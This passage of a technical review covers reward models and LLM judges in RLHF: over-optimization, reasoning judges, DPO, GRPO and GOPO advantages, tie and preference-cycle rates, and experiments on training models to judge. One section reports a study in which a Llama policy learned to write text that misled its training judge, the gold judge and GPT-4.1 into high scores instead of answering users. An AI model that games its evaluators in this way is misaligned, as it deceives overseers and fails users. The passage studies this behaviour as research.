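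Two remedies for over-optimization have had limited success. One is to retrain the reward model on updated human feedback, which slows it but helps less with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The other is to treat the reward model as uncertain and optimize for unfavorable cases. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary PPO, probably because such methods can be too cautious.

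### Reasoning judges as the source of reward

The 2022 proxies were all scalar models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses to general user prompts on a whole-number scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models on these scores.

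Judges without reasoning learned by supervised fine-tuning to output the score alone. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and score, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's score. A judge that gives 4 when the gold score is 7 earns 0.89, and an invalid score earns −1. In practice, GRPO mainly repaired formatting. Before it, 5 to 10% of judgements were malformed, for instance because they never stopped, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

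The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges hadn't seen. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a response earned 7.4 if the judge assigned a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that didn't reason, the curves looked like those of 2022. Most policies eventually got 9, the highest score, from the judge they trained on, but their gold scores rose and then fell badly. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the fall. Adding a distance penalty to a run with that judge didn't help at any of the four strengths tested, which agrees with the 2022 result.

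Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also received nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their gold scores kept rising, fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score still fell in the end, though less than with a 1.7B judge that didn't reason.

### What the high gold scores measured

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses and found that Llama 3.1 8B had learned to mislead the judge. Throughout these responses, it wrote text that gave the judge false grounds for a high score instead of doing what the user asked. The judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative responses, because the researchers had seen some in earlier tests. They strengthened the instructions several times, including with rules against this strategy, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

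The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below o3 at 92.4%. On its hard prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, had also learned to mislead judges. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard.

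The responses show that at least one policy hacked its reward more thoroughly than the others, since it fooled the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 together. The gold scores alone would suggest that the reasoning judges resisted reward hacking. The slow early rise may include real improvement, but no people rated the responses from that stage. A rising gold score is good evidence of quality only while the gold model is hard to fool, and a small policy learned to fool this one within about 1,100 steps.

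### Why agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide

The study also varied the judges, and their agreement with the gold judge didn't predict what happened to the policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Effect on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
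| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 86.0 | Higher gold scores than with short reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Gold score kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | Gold score kept rising |

The 8B judge trained with GRPO alone and the 4B judge that imitated long reasoning agreed with the gold judge equally well, but only the 4B judge led to policies with high gold scores. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised the 14B judge's agreement above that of every reasoning judge, but the policies still ended in reward hacking. The policies' gold scores also improved as the 8B judges' reasoning grew from an average of about 43 tokens to 200 and then 982.

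Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that detailed supervision of the process can be better than supervision of the score alone. But a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them would get a high score from both judges. A judge trained with GRPO alone would have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those would get a low gold score. This would explain the results in the table even if the imitating judges were no better at recognizing quality. It can't be the full explanation, because the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1.

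*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reached a conflicting result. It compared judges that output only an answer with judges that think first, in eight matched pairings of policy and judge. The thinking judges did better in tests on fixed data, but the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven pairings. The exception was the pairing of the smallest policy (0.6B parameters) with a 4B judge. There, the thinking judge's policy peaked at 1048 on an Elo scale, against 1013 for the answer-only judge's policy, which means an expected win rate of only about 55%.

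Differences in how the judges were trained may explain part of this conflict. The thinking judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* were trained with GRPO, and judges trained with GRPO alone also did poorly in the study by Liu and colleagues. The high gold scores in that study also came late in training, after the policy had learned to mislead judges, so a shorter run wouldn't have reached them. On present evidence, written reasoning improves judges' accuracy on benchmarks more reliably than it makes judges safe to optimize against.

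### Judges trained on the policy's own responses

Mathematics provides a firmer test because the final answers are known, so a policy can't raise its measured accuracy just by earning higher scores from a judge. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta, uses mathematics to test the whole process of training a judge by reinforcement learning and then training a policy on the judge's scores. Several of the researchers also developed J1.

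The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, such as equations with many equivalent forms. gpt-oss-120b labelled each response right or wrong, which gave a balanced set of 18,774 examples. GRPO then trained Qwen3-32B as a pointwise judge, with a reward of 1 whenever its score matched the label. The judge's accuracy on held-out responses rose from 70.3% to 81.1%.

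In the second stage, the policy trained on 3,000 hard-to-check problems without reference answers. The table shows its percentage accuracy afterwards on five mathematics competitions and a set of physics problems.

| Source of the reward | Type | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene 8B | Scalar | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 36.0 | 16.9 |
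| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative, untrained | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Generative, untrained | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Generative, untrained | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generative, untrained | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Generative, trained | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The policy gained more from judging its own responses than from any scalar model, including one that Whitehouse and colleagues describe as the best public reward model on RewardBench 2. Size alone therefore can't explain the advantage of generative judges. But the Skywork model is built on Llama 3.1 8B, which did no better than Skywork when used as a generative judge. Perhaps the Qwen judges did well because they are good at mathematics and can work out the answer. Unlike the scalar models, the best judge had also trained on this policy's responses, so the comparison is less controlled than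 the one with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge.

Training the judge seems to have improved the policy only a little. The policy trained with the trained 32B judge scored 1.5 points higher on mathematics than the one trained with the untrained judge, but most of that lead comes from HMMT 2024, where the scores were 33.3% and 26.7%. Those two scores appear to come from a single attempt at each of 30 problems, while the other competition scores average 16 attempts. Without HMMT 2024, the lead shrinks to about 0.3 points, even though training raised the judge's accuracy by nearly 11 points.

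Training a judge on responses from the wrong source may even make it a worse reward. The researchers trained two more 32B judges in the same way, one on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on those from Qwen3-8B. Both judges improved on held-out responses from their own source. Using them as rewards led to averages of 41.1% and 40.4%, compared with 41.9% for the untrained judge. Leaving out HMMT 2024 doesn't change the order. Razin and colleagues found much the same with scalar models. Training a 1.7B judge on its own responses also didn't improve its accuracy, which stayed at 57%.

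### Comparison with rule-based checking

When a reference answer exists, developers can have a program compare it with the policy's answer, or give it to the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues trained policies both ways, on problems that are easy for a program to check and on problems that are hard for it. These are the average accuracies on the five competitions, in percent:

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
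|---|---|---|
| Scalar model (Skywork), no reference answer | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained judge, no reference answer | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Program, with reference answer | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained judge, with reference answer | 40.9 | 43.2 |

On hard-to-check problems, the program was nearly useless as a reward, since the starting policy already scored 35.2%. The program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. On easy-to-check problems, the judge with a reference answer led the program by just 1.3 points, which could be chance. A reasoning judge therefore makes more problems usable for training but isn't clearly a better reward where a program already works. Giving the judge a reference answer raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 92.4%, but the policies trained with and without the reference answer were about equally good.

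The evidence on open-ended prompts is weaker. For these, Whitehouse and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B compare pairs of its own responses instead of using a trained judge. After training on 1,000 prompts, it won 8.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, against 6.0% after training with the Skywork model. On creative writing it scored 14.7%, below the 15.8% reached with the Athene model. GPT-4.1 was again the evaluator, and a better score from it doesn't prove that a response is better.

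In both studies of reasoning judges, accuracy on fixed data was a poor predictor of how good a reward a judge would be. Judges trained by reinforcement learning without imitation led to reward hacking in general chat but to real gains in mathematics. Untrained judges brought only limited improvement in chat but most of the improvement in mathematics. The subject probably matters a great deal, because the policy has fewer ways to make a wrong mathematical answer look right. The mathematics runs were also much shorter, with at most 256,000 responses scored, compared with over a million in the longest chat runs. A weakness that takes a long search to find might therefore not have appeared in mathematics.

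### What DPO avoids, and what it doesn't

In the chat experiments, half of the 64 graphics processors ran only the reasoning judge, for up to 120 hours per policy. DPO optimizes responses directly and needs no judge during training, so the policy has no learned score to exploit.

Optimizing responses directly still leads to over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured it for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, which fit with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Policies with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the loss for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Evidently,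 a policy trained without a separate reward model still tends to learn the flaws in the preference data.

DPO also has a weakness that follows directly from its loss, which depends only on how the preferred response has changed relative to the rejected one. In the earlier ocean example, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other gave a term of 0.14 inside $\sigma$. Now suppose instead that the probability of the preferred answer halves and that of the rejected answer falls to an eighth:

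$$0.1 \times \left(\log \tfrac{1}{2} - \log \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = 0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14.$$

The loss is the same, although the policy has become less likely to write the response that people preferred. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than the two being compared. This is called likelihood displacement. It can easily happen because two answers to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less probable tends to make the other less probable too. DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it cannot detect where the probability went. A method that samples and scores new responses may penalize the bad ones.

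A judge that outputs only one of two verdicts can't have this problem, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so making the wrong verdict less likely makes the right one more likely. This advantage of a small output space applies only to the verdict itself.

### Which preference pairs are useful

If DPO learns mostly from the contrast between two responses, the preferred response may not need to be very good. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, with an 8B Nemotron model as the policy. They made one set of pairs from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, preferring its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. For another set, they preferred a weak 7B model's output to a weaker 3B model's, without checking any answers. DPO improved the policy by similar amounts on both sets. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model's solutions made the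 policy worse, so the benefit came from the comparison rather than from imitation.

The researchers then kept the 3B model as the source of rejected solutions and took the preferred ones from increasingly capable models. Results in mathematics hardly changed, perhaps because the policy was already good at it, but performance on science and programming improved steadily. gpt-oss-120b rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence, which is how well each step follows from the one before. The average gap in step coherence between preferred and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 with the 7B model to 2.08 with a 49B model.

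In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. They built pairs from a single 4B model's solutions to 3,500 problems, covering all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The policy scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another raised it to 71.9%. The other two combinations fell in between, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. On science questions, the two sets with incorrect rejected solutions did slightly better (57.3% and 57.1%) than the two with correct rejected solutions (56.7% and 56.6%). Lee and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that DPO's updates often push the policy away from rejected responses more strongly than they pull it towards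 preferred ones.

The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, so the ranking of the four sets is uncertain. Still, it is striking that a policy can improve when trained on pairs whose labels favor the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from further training on mathematical text, largely regardless of the labels. A judge should be more sensitive to systematic label errors than DPO is in this experiment, because rewarding it for preferring the incorrect solution would teach it to give wrong verdicts.

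Pairs with a large gap in quality seem to be the most useful. From 16,500 pairs of responses, each with one from a 32B model and one from the 3B model, Lee and colleagues selected those with the largest gaps on each criterion. Training on the top 5,000 gave accuracies within 0.65 points of the full set's 60% on hard mathematics problems, and step coherence was the most consistently effective criterion. Even the top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on these problems by up to 2.3 points. The study didn't compare the top 5,000 with 5,000 random pairs, so part of the result may only mean that the benefit of more data levels off early. But selecting pairs by the size of the gap also gives DPO some information about how much better one response is, which ordinary preference labels leave out.

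## Measurements of tied and contradictory rewards

Developers can select preference pairs with a large gap in quality for DPO, but GRPO trains a policy on groups of responses it has just written to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. A judge's accuracy on benchmark pairs is weak evidence that it can distinguish responses this close. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses are good, and a judge approves every response. The judge is 95% accurate, but all its rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. Several recent studies therefore measure the rewards themselves, by counting how often they tie within a group and how often a judge's verdicts contradict each other.

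### Tie rate and uniformity rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied judges that grade open-ended answers about medicine and science. Each prompt comes with a rubric, and each criterion $k$ in the rubric has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion ($z_k = 1$) or not ($z_k = 0$), and the reward is

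$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

Such a reward can take only a limited number of values. Four criteria of equal weight give five possible rewards, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. Quite different responses can also tie by coincidence. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first criterion and one that meets only the other two both get 0.5.

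The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward. Such groups give GRPO no signal. Zhang and colleagues give an example with eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 53.6%, but the group isn't uniform.

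GRPO still learns something from this group. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the advantages are +0.47 for each of the six tied responses, −0.28 for the response with reward 0.6, and −2.56 for the worst one. The update mostly teaches the policy to avoid the worst response. The tie does no harm if the six are equally good, but if one of them is clearly the best, the policy can't learn that from this reward.

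### Judge protocols, ties and trained policies

Zhang and colleagues varied how the judge reports its verdicts and measured the resulting ties and policies. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The larger gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies on two medical and two scientific test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change of protocol.

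Replacing the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, by about one point out of 100 on average, but in only three of the eight with the weaker judge.

The ratings from gpt-oss-20b were also less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations. This suggests that a less accurate judge can provide a better reward, although the two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable. Zhang and colleagues checked the verdicts against the majority vote of three stronger models. They checked the ratings against those models' average rating and gave partial credit for ratings close to it.

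By default, the judge considers one criterion at a time and writes a critique before its verdict. In other protocols, it gives the verdict first, omits the critique, or judges all the criteria in one call (batching). These results, in percent, are for Qwen3-1.7B in two of the four combinations of judge and subject. The public tests are HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science, and the held-out questions come from the same source as the training prompts.

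| Judge and subject | Protocol | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Public test | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8 | 6.2 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| | Verdict, then critique | 36.2 | 8.4 | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| | Verdict only | 69.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| | Batched | 35.9 | 6.9 | 25.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Critique, then verdict | 26.3 | 2.6 | 55.8 | 51.6 |
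| | Verdict, then critique | 33.6 | 5.9 | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| | Verdict only | 38.5 | 10.3 | 55.3 | 51.6 |
| | Batched | 63.6 | 33.8 | 54.7 | 49.4 |

In medicine, omitting the critique made nearly 39% of the groups useless because their rewards were tied, but the policy did as well as under the default protocol. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single run. In science, batching produced almost as many tied groups, and the policy lost one to two points. But batching also made the small judge more lenient, particularly towards criteria early and in the middle of the list, so wrong verdicts may have caused the loss rather than ties.

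In both subjects, the small judge produced more ties when it gave its verdict before writing its critique rather than after, but the policies trained on these verdict-first judgements scored higher in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge often writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. A low tie rate, like high accuracy, is therefore not a sufficient guide on its own. Ties waste samples, but a run can lose many samples this way, whereas a wrong ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

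### A constant score adds no ranking

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove what happens when a judge gives every response in a group the same score. They train a planner, a policy that writes only the reasoning for a problem. A second model with fixed weights, the executor, reads the reasoning and writes the final answer or program. If $q_i$ is the executor's chance of success with reasoning $i$, $q_0$ its chance without any reasoning, and $s_i$ the judge's score for the reasoning, the expected reward is

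$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_i\,(q_i - q_0).$$

The factor $q_i - q_0$ is the uplift, which measures how much the reasoning helps. If every $s_i$ equals the same constant $c$, the expression becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$. The second term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$, which leaves the same advantages as there would be without the judge.

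Suppose $q_0 = 0.4$ and two pieces of reasoning give success rates of 0.8 and 0.5. With $c = 1$ the rewards are 0.6 and 0.3, and with $c = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and 0.275. The advantages are +1 and −1 for both values of $c$.

Han and colleagues observed nearly this case. They used Qwen2.5-7B, given a rubric for grading reasoning, as the judge while training a planner for programming problems. The judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples. The planner-executor system then solved 51.5% of the test problems, compared with 52.3% when the reward was correctness alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The system solved 54.9% with a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it.

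In a test on mathematics, that reward model scored sound reasoning above a damaged version of it 99% of the time. But when Han and colleagues added its score to the correctness reward without multiplying by the uplift, the system solved 51.6% of the programming problems, no better than with the correctness reward alone. They explain that reasoning can be coherent and still leave out the detail the executor needs. This is perhaps the clearest case of an accurate scorer that makes a poor reward, although they measured its accuracy on mathematics and its effect on programming. The remedy, multiplying by the uplift, also takes a lot of computation, because estimating the uplift took three executor runs with the reasoning and three without it.

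### Preference cycles

Pairwise judges can rank responses more finely than a short rubric, but their verdicts may contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no assignment of scores can agree with all three verdicts. If the reward is the number of wins minus the number of losses, each response gets 0, so the rewards in the group are uniform.

In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure how often a judge's preferences contradict each other. For each prompt, they draw a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison and no arrow for a tie. The conflict rate is the share of prompts whose graph contains a cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point. On RewardBench 2, which has four responses per prompt, the rate averaged 4.9% across several judges and reached 6.7%. A judge that decided all six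 comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. The conflict rate should be higher in training, where groups can be larger and the responses are usually more alike.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove the cycles by deleting the fewest verdicts needed to break them all. For groups of up to ten responses, a program can find these verdicts by trying the possibilities. Each response's reward is then its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

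Suppose the judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, except that it also prefers D to A. Every cycle includes that one verdict, so deleting it is enough:

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | Advantage | After deleting "D beats A" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.26 |

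The single contradiction had created two ties, and deleting it restores the full ranking. But the method doesn't determine a ranking for the simple cycle of A, B and C, because deleting any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle and each choice puts a different response first. Rewards of 0 for all three would be a fairer summary of the judge's verdicts.

Removing cycles from the judge's preferences slightly improved Arena-Hard scores after training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy scored 48.5% on Arena-Hard when the judge rated responses separately, 51.4% when the rewards were win rates from all pairs, and 52.7% when cycles were also removed. With a smaller policy and a related training algorithm, removing cycles raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.8% to 52.3% but slightly lowered the score on a writing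 benchmark.

They also repeated the GRPO experiment with four different instructions for the judge:

| Instructions | Judge's accuracy | Conflict rate | Policy, win rates | Policy, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7 | 6.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| P5 | 84.2 | 6.3 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| P3 | 82.0 | 5.7 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| P4 | 76.8 | 2.3 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

The least accurate instructions gave the best policy under plain win rates, though only by 0.2 points. Accuracy and the conflict rate rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Ties may explain part of this correlation. A tie can't create a cycle because it adds no arrow to the graph, so a judge that called every comparison a tie would have a conflict rate of zero. But a tie counts as an error when the benchmark has a preferred response.

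The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain. Each score is the highest reached at any step of two runs, so it doesn't show variation between runs or any later decline. With instructions P5, reversing conflicting verdicts gave 51.0%, below the 51.2% for leaving the cycles in. Yet in the four-response example, reversing "D beats A" would give scores of +3, +1, −1 and −3, in the same order as deleting it. Either the reversal procedure picked the wrong verdicts, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest, or differences of a point or so are partly due to chance.

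The paper's evidence concerns the quality of the final policy and how much it depends on the judge, not the "stable reinforcement learning" in the title. Across three judges, the policy's score varied by 0.7 points with cycles removed and by 2.5 points with win rates.

### Ranks in place of scores

Developers can also get a ranking without any pairwise comparisons, by sorting the scores of an ordinary reward model. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that a model trained on preference pairs has learned which response is better, but not reliably by how much. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, keeps the order of the scores and discards the rest. With $G$ responses, the one ranked $\rho$ receives the advantage

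$$\hat{A} = 2 - (\rho - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

GOPO always gives the best response +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. For the earlier scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, GRPO gives advantages of 0, −1.07, −0.53 and +1.60, while GOPO gives +0.67, −2, −0.67 and +2. If the reward model mistakenly scores the last response 9.0 instead of 2.4, GRPO's advantages for the other three all fall between −0.54 and −0.61, which gives the policy little signal about which of them is better. GOPO's advantages don't change, because the responses are still ranked in the same order.

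Choi and colleagues compared GOPO and GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using scalar reward models. GPT-5 preferred the 8B GOPO policy to the GRPO policy at the same training step in 52 to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59% on general chat. GOPO typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. These gains require no extra calls to the reward model.

Part of the speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, but in GOPO it is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, or 1.71 for the groups of eight in these experiments. The GOPO policies also moved away from the starting model faster, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that measured reward normally rises with that distance. A comparison at equal distance would show whether ranks produce a better policy or just a faster one. The theory is mixed on run stability. GOPO's gradients vary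 more than GRPO's in small groups, but they stay bounded as groups grow, while the bound for GRPO slowly increases.

Ranking also works badly when rewards are tied. The formula gives every response its own rank, so in the earlier group with six rewards of 0.8, those six responses would receive advantages from +2 down to −0.86 in an arbitrary order. Giving tied responses their average rank would assign +0.57 to each. Ranking therefore suits the continuous scores of a scalar model better than the scores from a short rubric.

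### Pairwise rewards with both orders judged

Comparing every pair of responses in a group takes many judge calls, and a single comparison can reflect position bias. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems when training small Qwen models for role-play. It divides the group into random pairs and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward, and one that loses both times gets a negative reward. If the verdict changes with the order, both responses are dropped from the update instead of getting a reward of zero. When this happens to every pair, the prompt contributes nothing at that step.

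The reward for winning is also multiplied by the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by the response's own length, so if the shortest winner has 100 words, a winner with 200 words gets half the reward. Another term rewards responses that differ in meaning from others in the group. Cao and colleagues report better role-play than with GRPO and about 30% more clusters of distinct responses, but because the method combines several changes, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the pairwise reward.

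Dropping inconsistent pairs loses some data. CompassJudger-7B, for example, reversed its verdict on 31% of difficult pairs. At that rate, a group of eight responses would keep 5.5 on average and lose all eight about 1% of the time. This loss seems worthwhile if the judge's verdicts on the pairs it reverses are random.

The number of judge calls for eight responses varies greatly between methods:

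| Method | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One score per response | 8 |
| Ten rubric criteria, judged separately | 80 |
| Ten rubric criteria, batched | 8 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 |
| Four random pairs, both orders | 8 |

Random pairing takes as little compute as scoring each response once, but the choice of opponent adds noise. The fourth-best of eight responses beats a random opponent four times in seven, so it gets a negative reward almost as often as a positive one. This noise averages out over many draws. If the judge never contradicts itself and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a response's average reward is exactly half its GOPO advantage, and its wins minus losses over all 28 pairs are proportional to that advantage. With a consistent judge, ranks, complete comparisons and random pairs therefore give the same average reward up to a scale factor, and differ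 only in compute and noise.

### What is lost without the size of a difference

All three methods therefore treat the responses as evenly spaced in quality. Suppose seven responses score close to 0.9 and one contains a dangerous error and scores 0. GRPO gives the seven an advantage of about +0.38 and the bad one −2.65. GOPO gives the bad one −2 and the second-worst −1.43, although the second-worst is almost as good as the best. GOPO makes three of the good responses less probable because of score differences that may be noise.

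GRPO already discards the overall scale of a judge's scores when it divides by their standard deviation. Converting the scores to ranks also discards the relative gaps between them, so the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for preference labels applies even if the original scores contained the missing information.

Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from finer ratings, which help partly by breaking ties, and ranks preserve that part of the benefit. The gaps between scores are also worth keeping if a score of 0 reliably means a dangerous answer, but probably not if the scorer was trained only on pairwise labels.

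Part of the instability attributed to generating therefore comes from how developers build the score. In these experiments, changing only the scoring or the way it entered the update usually moved the quality of the final policy by up to about four points. There is much less evidence on run stability. Zhang and colleagues found that results varied more across repeated runs with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in 11 of 16 comparisons, so fewer ties didn't make the outcome more repeatable. Developers can detect some of these faults before training by measuring tie, uniformity and conflict rates on a sample of the policy's own responses, which requires no human labels.

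## Experiments that train on judging and test generation

The most direct way to compare judging and generating as training targets is to train two copies of the same model on the same preference pairs, one to judge and one to generate, and then test both copies on both tasks. Comparing run stability would also require repeating each kind of training several times and reporting how much the results vary. No published study appears to have done all of this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeated its training of DPO policies and scalar reward models with five seeds each, but it scored the policies and reward models on different benchmarks, so their spreads aren't comparable. It also had no judge trained by reinforcement learning.

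Several studies meet a weaker standard: they reward a model only for its judgements, then test the responses it writes. If those responses improve, training on judging has transferred to generation. The studies mainly measure accuracy on new problems and response length. They provide little evidence on run stability because they generally report one training run per method. Most also use mathematics or programming problems, where a rule, not taste, determines the labels.

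### The same mathematics problems under both targets

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of the two targets in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used GRPO to train two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps and with the same batch size. One copy earned a reward when its final answer was correct, and the other when it correctly judged whether a given solution was right.

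The solutions came from the model being trained. At each step it wrote eight solutions to every problem in the batch, and a program checked the answers. The researchers then chose a varied sample with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, leaving out problems that the model had failed all eight times. These are the averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Trained to generate: accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Trained to judge: accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
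|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Average accuracy was about the same under both targets, but scores on individual tests differed more. The 7B model trained to judge scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, a broad set of problems, but 6.4 points lower on the harder AIME 2025 competition. The clearest difference was in length, with the 7B model trained to judge using about a quarter as many tokens.

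The model trained to generate may have been easy to match, because that training achieved very little at the 1.5B size. The comparison doesn't include averages for the untrained models, but the researchers report some majority votes over 32 answers from the 1.5B model. On MATH500, the vote was correct 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training on generating and 55.2% after training on judging. Training on judging took more computation per step, because the model had to write the solutions as well as the judgements.

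A judge that works through a mathematics problem also practises solving it, so it isn't surprising that learning to judge helps with solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues propose more specifically that the model learns to notice and correct its own mistakes. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions and asked the models to continue them. The 7B model trained to judge recovered considerably more often than the one trained to generate, which did only slightly better than the untrained model. This supports their explanation, but the test resembles the judge's training, in which half the solutions it read were wrong.

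### Ranking a model's own programs

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, moved the experiment to programming and replaced the verdict with a ranking. Their method, DuST (Dual Self-Training), works as follows:

1. The untrained model writes 64 programs for each of about 10,000 competition problems.
2. A computer runs every program on the problem's tests and labels it correct only if it passes all of them.
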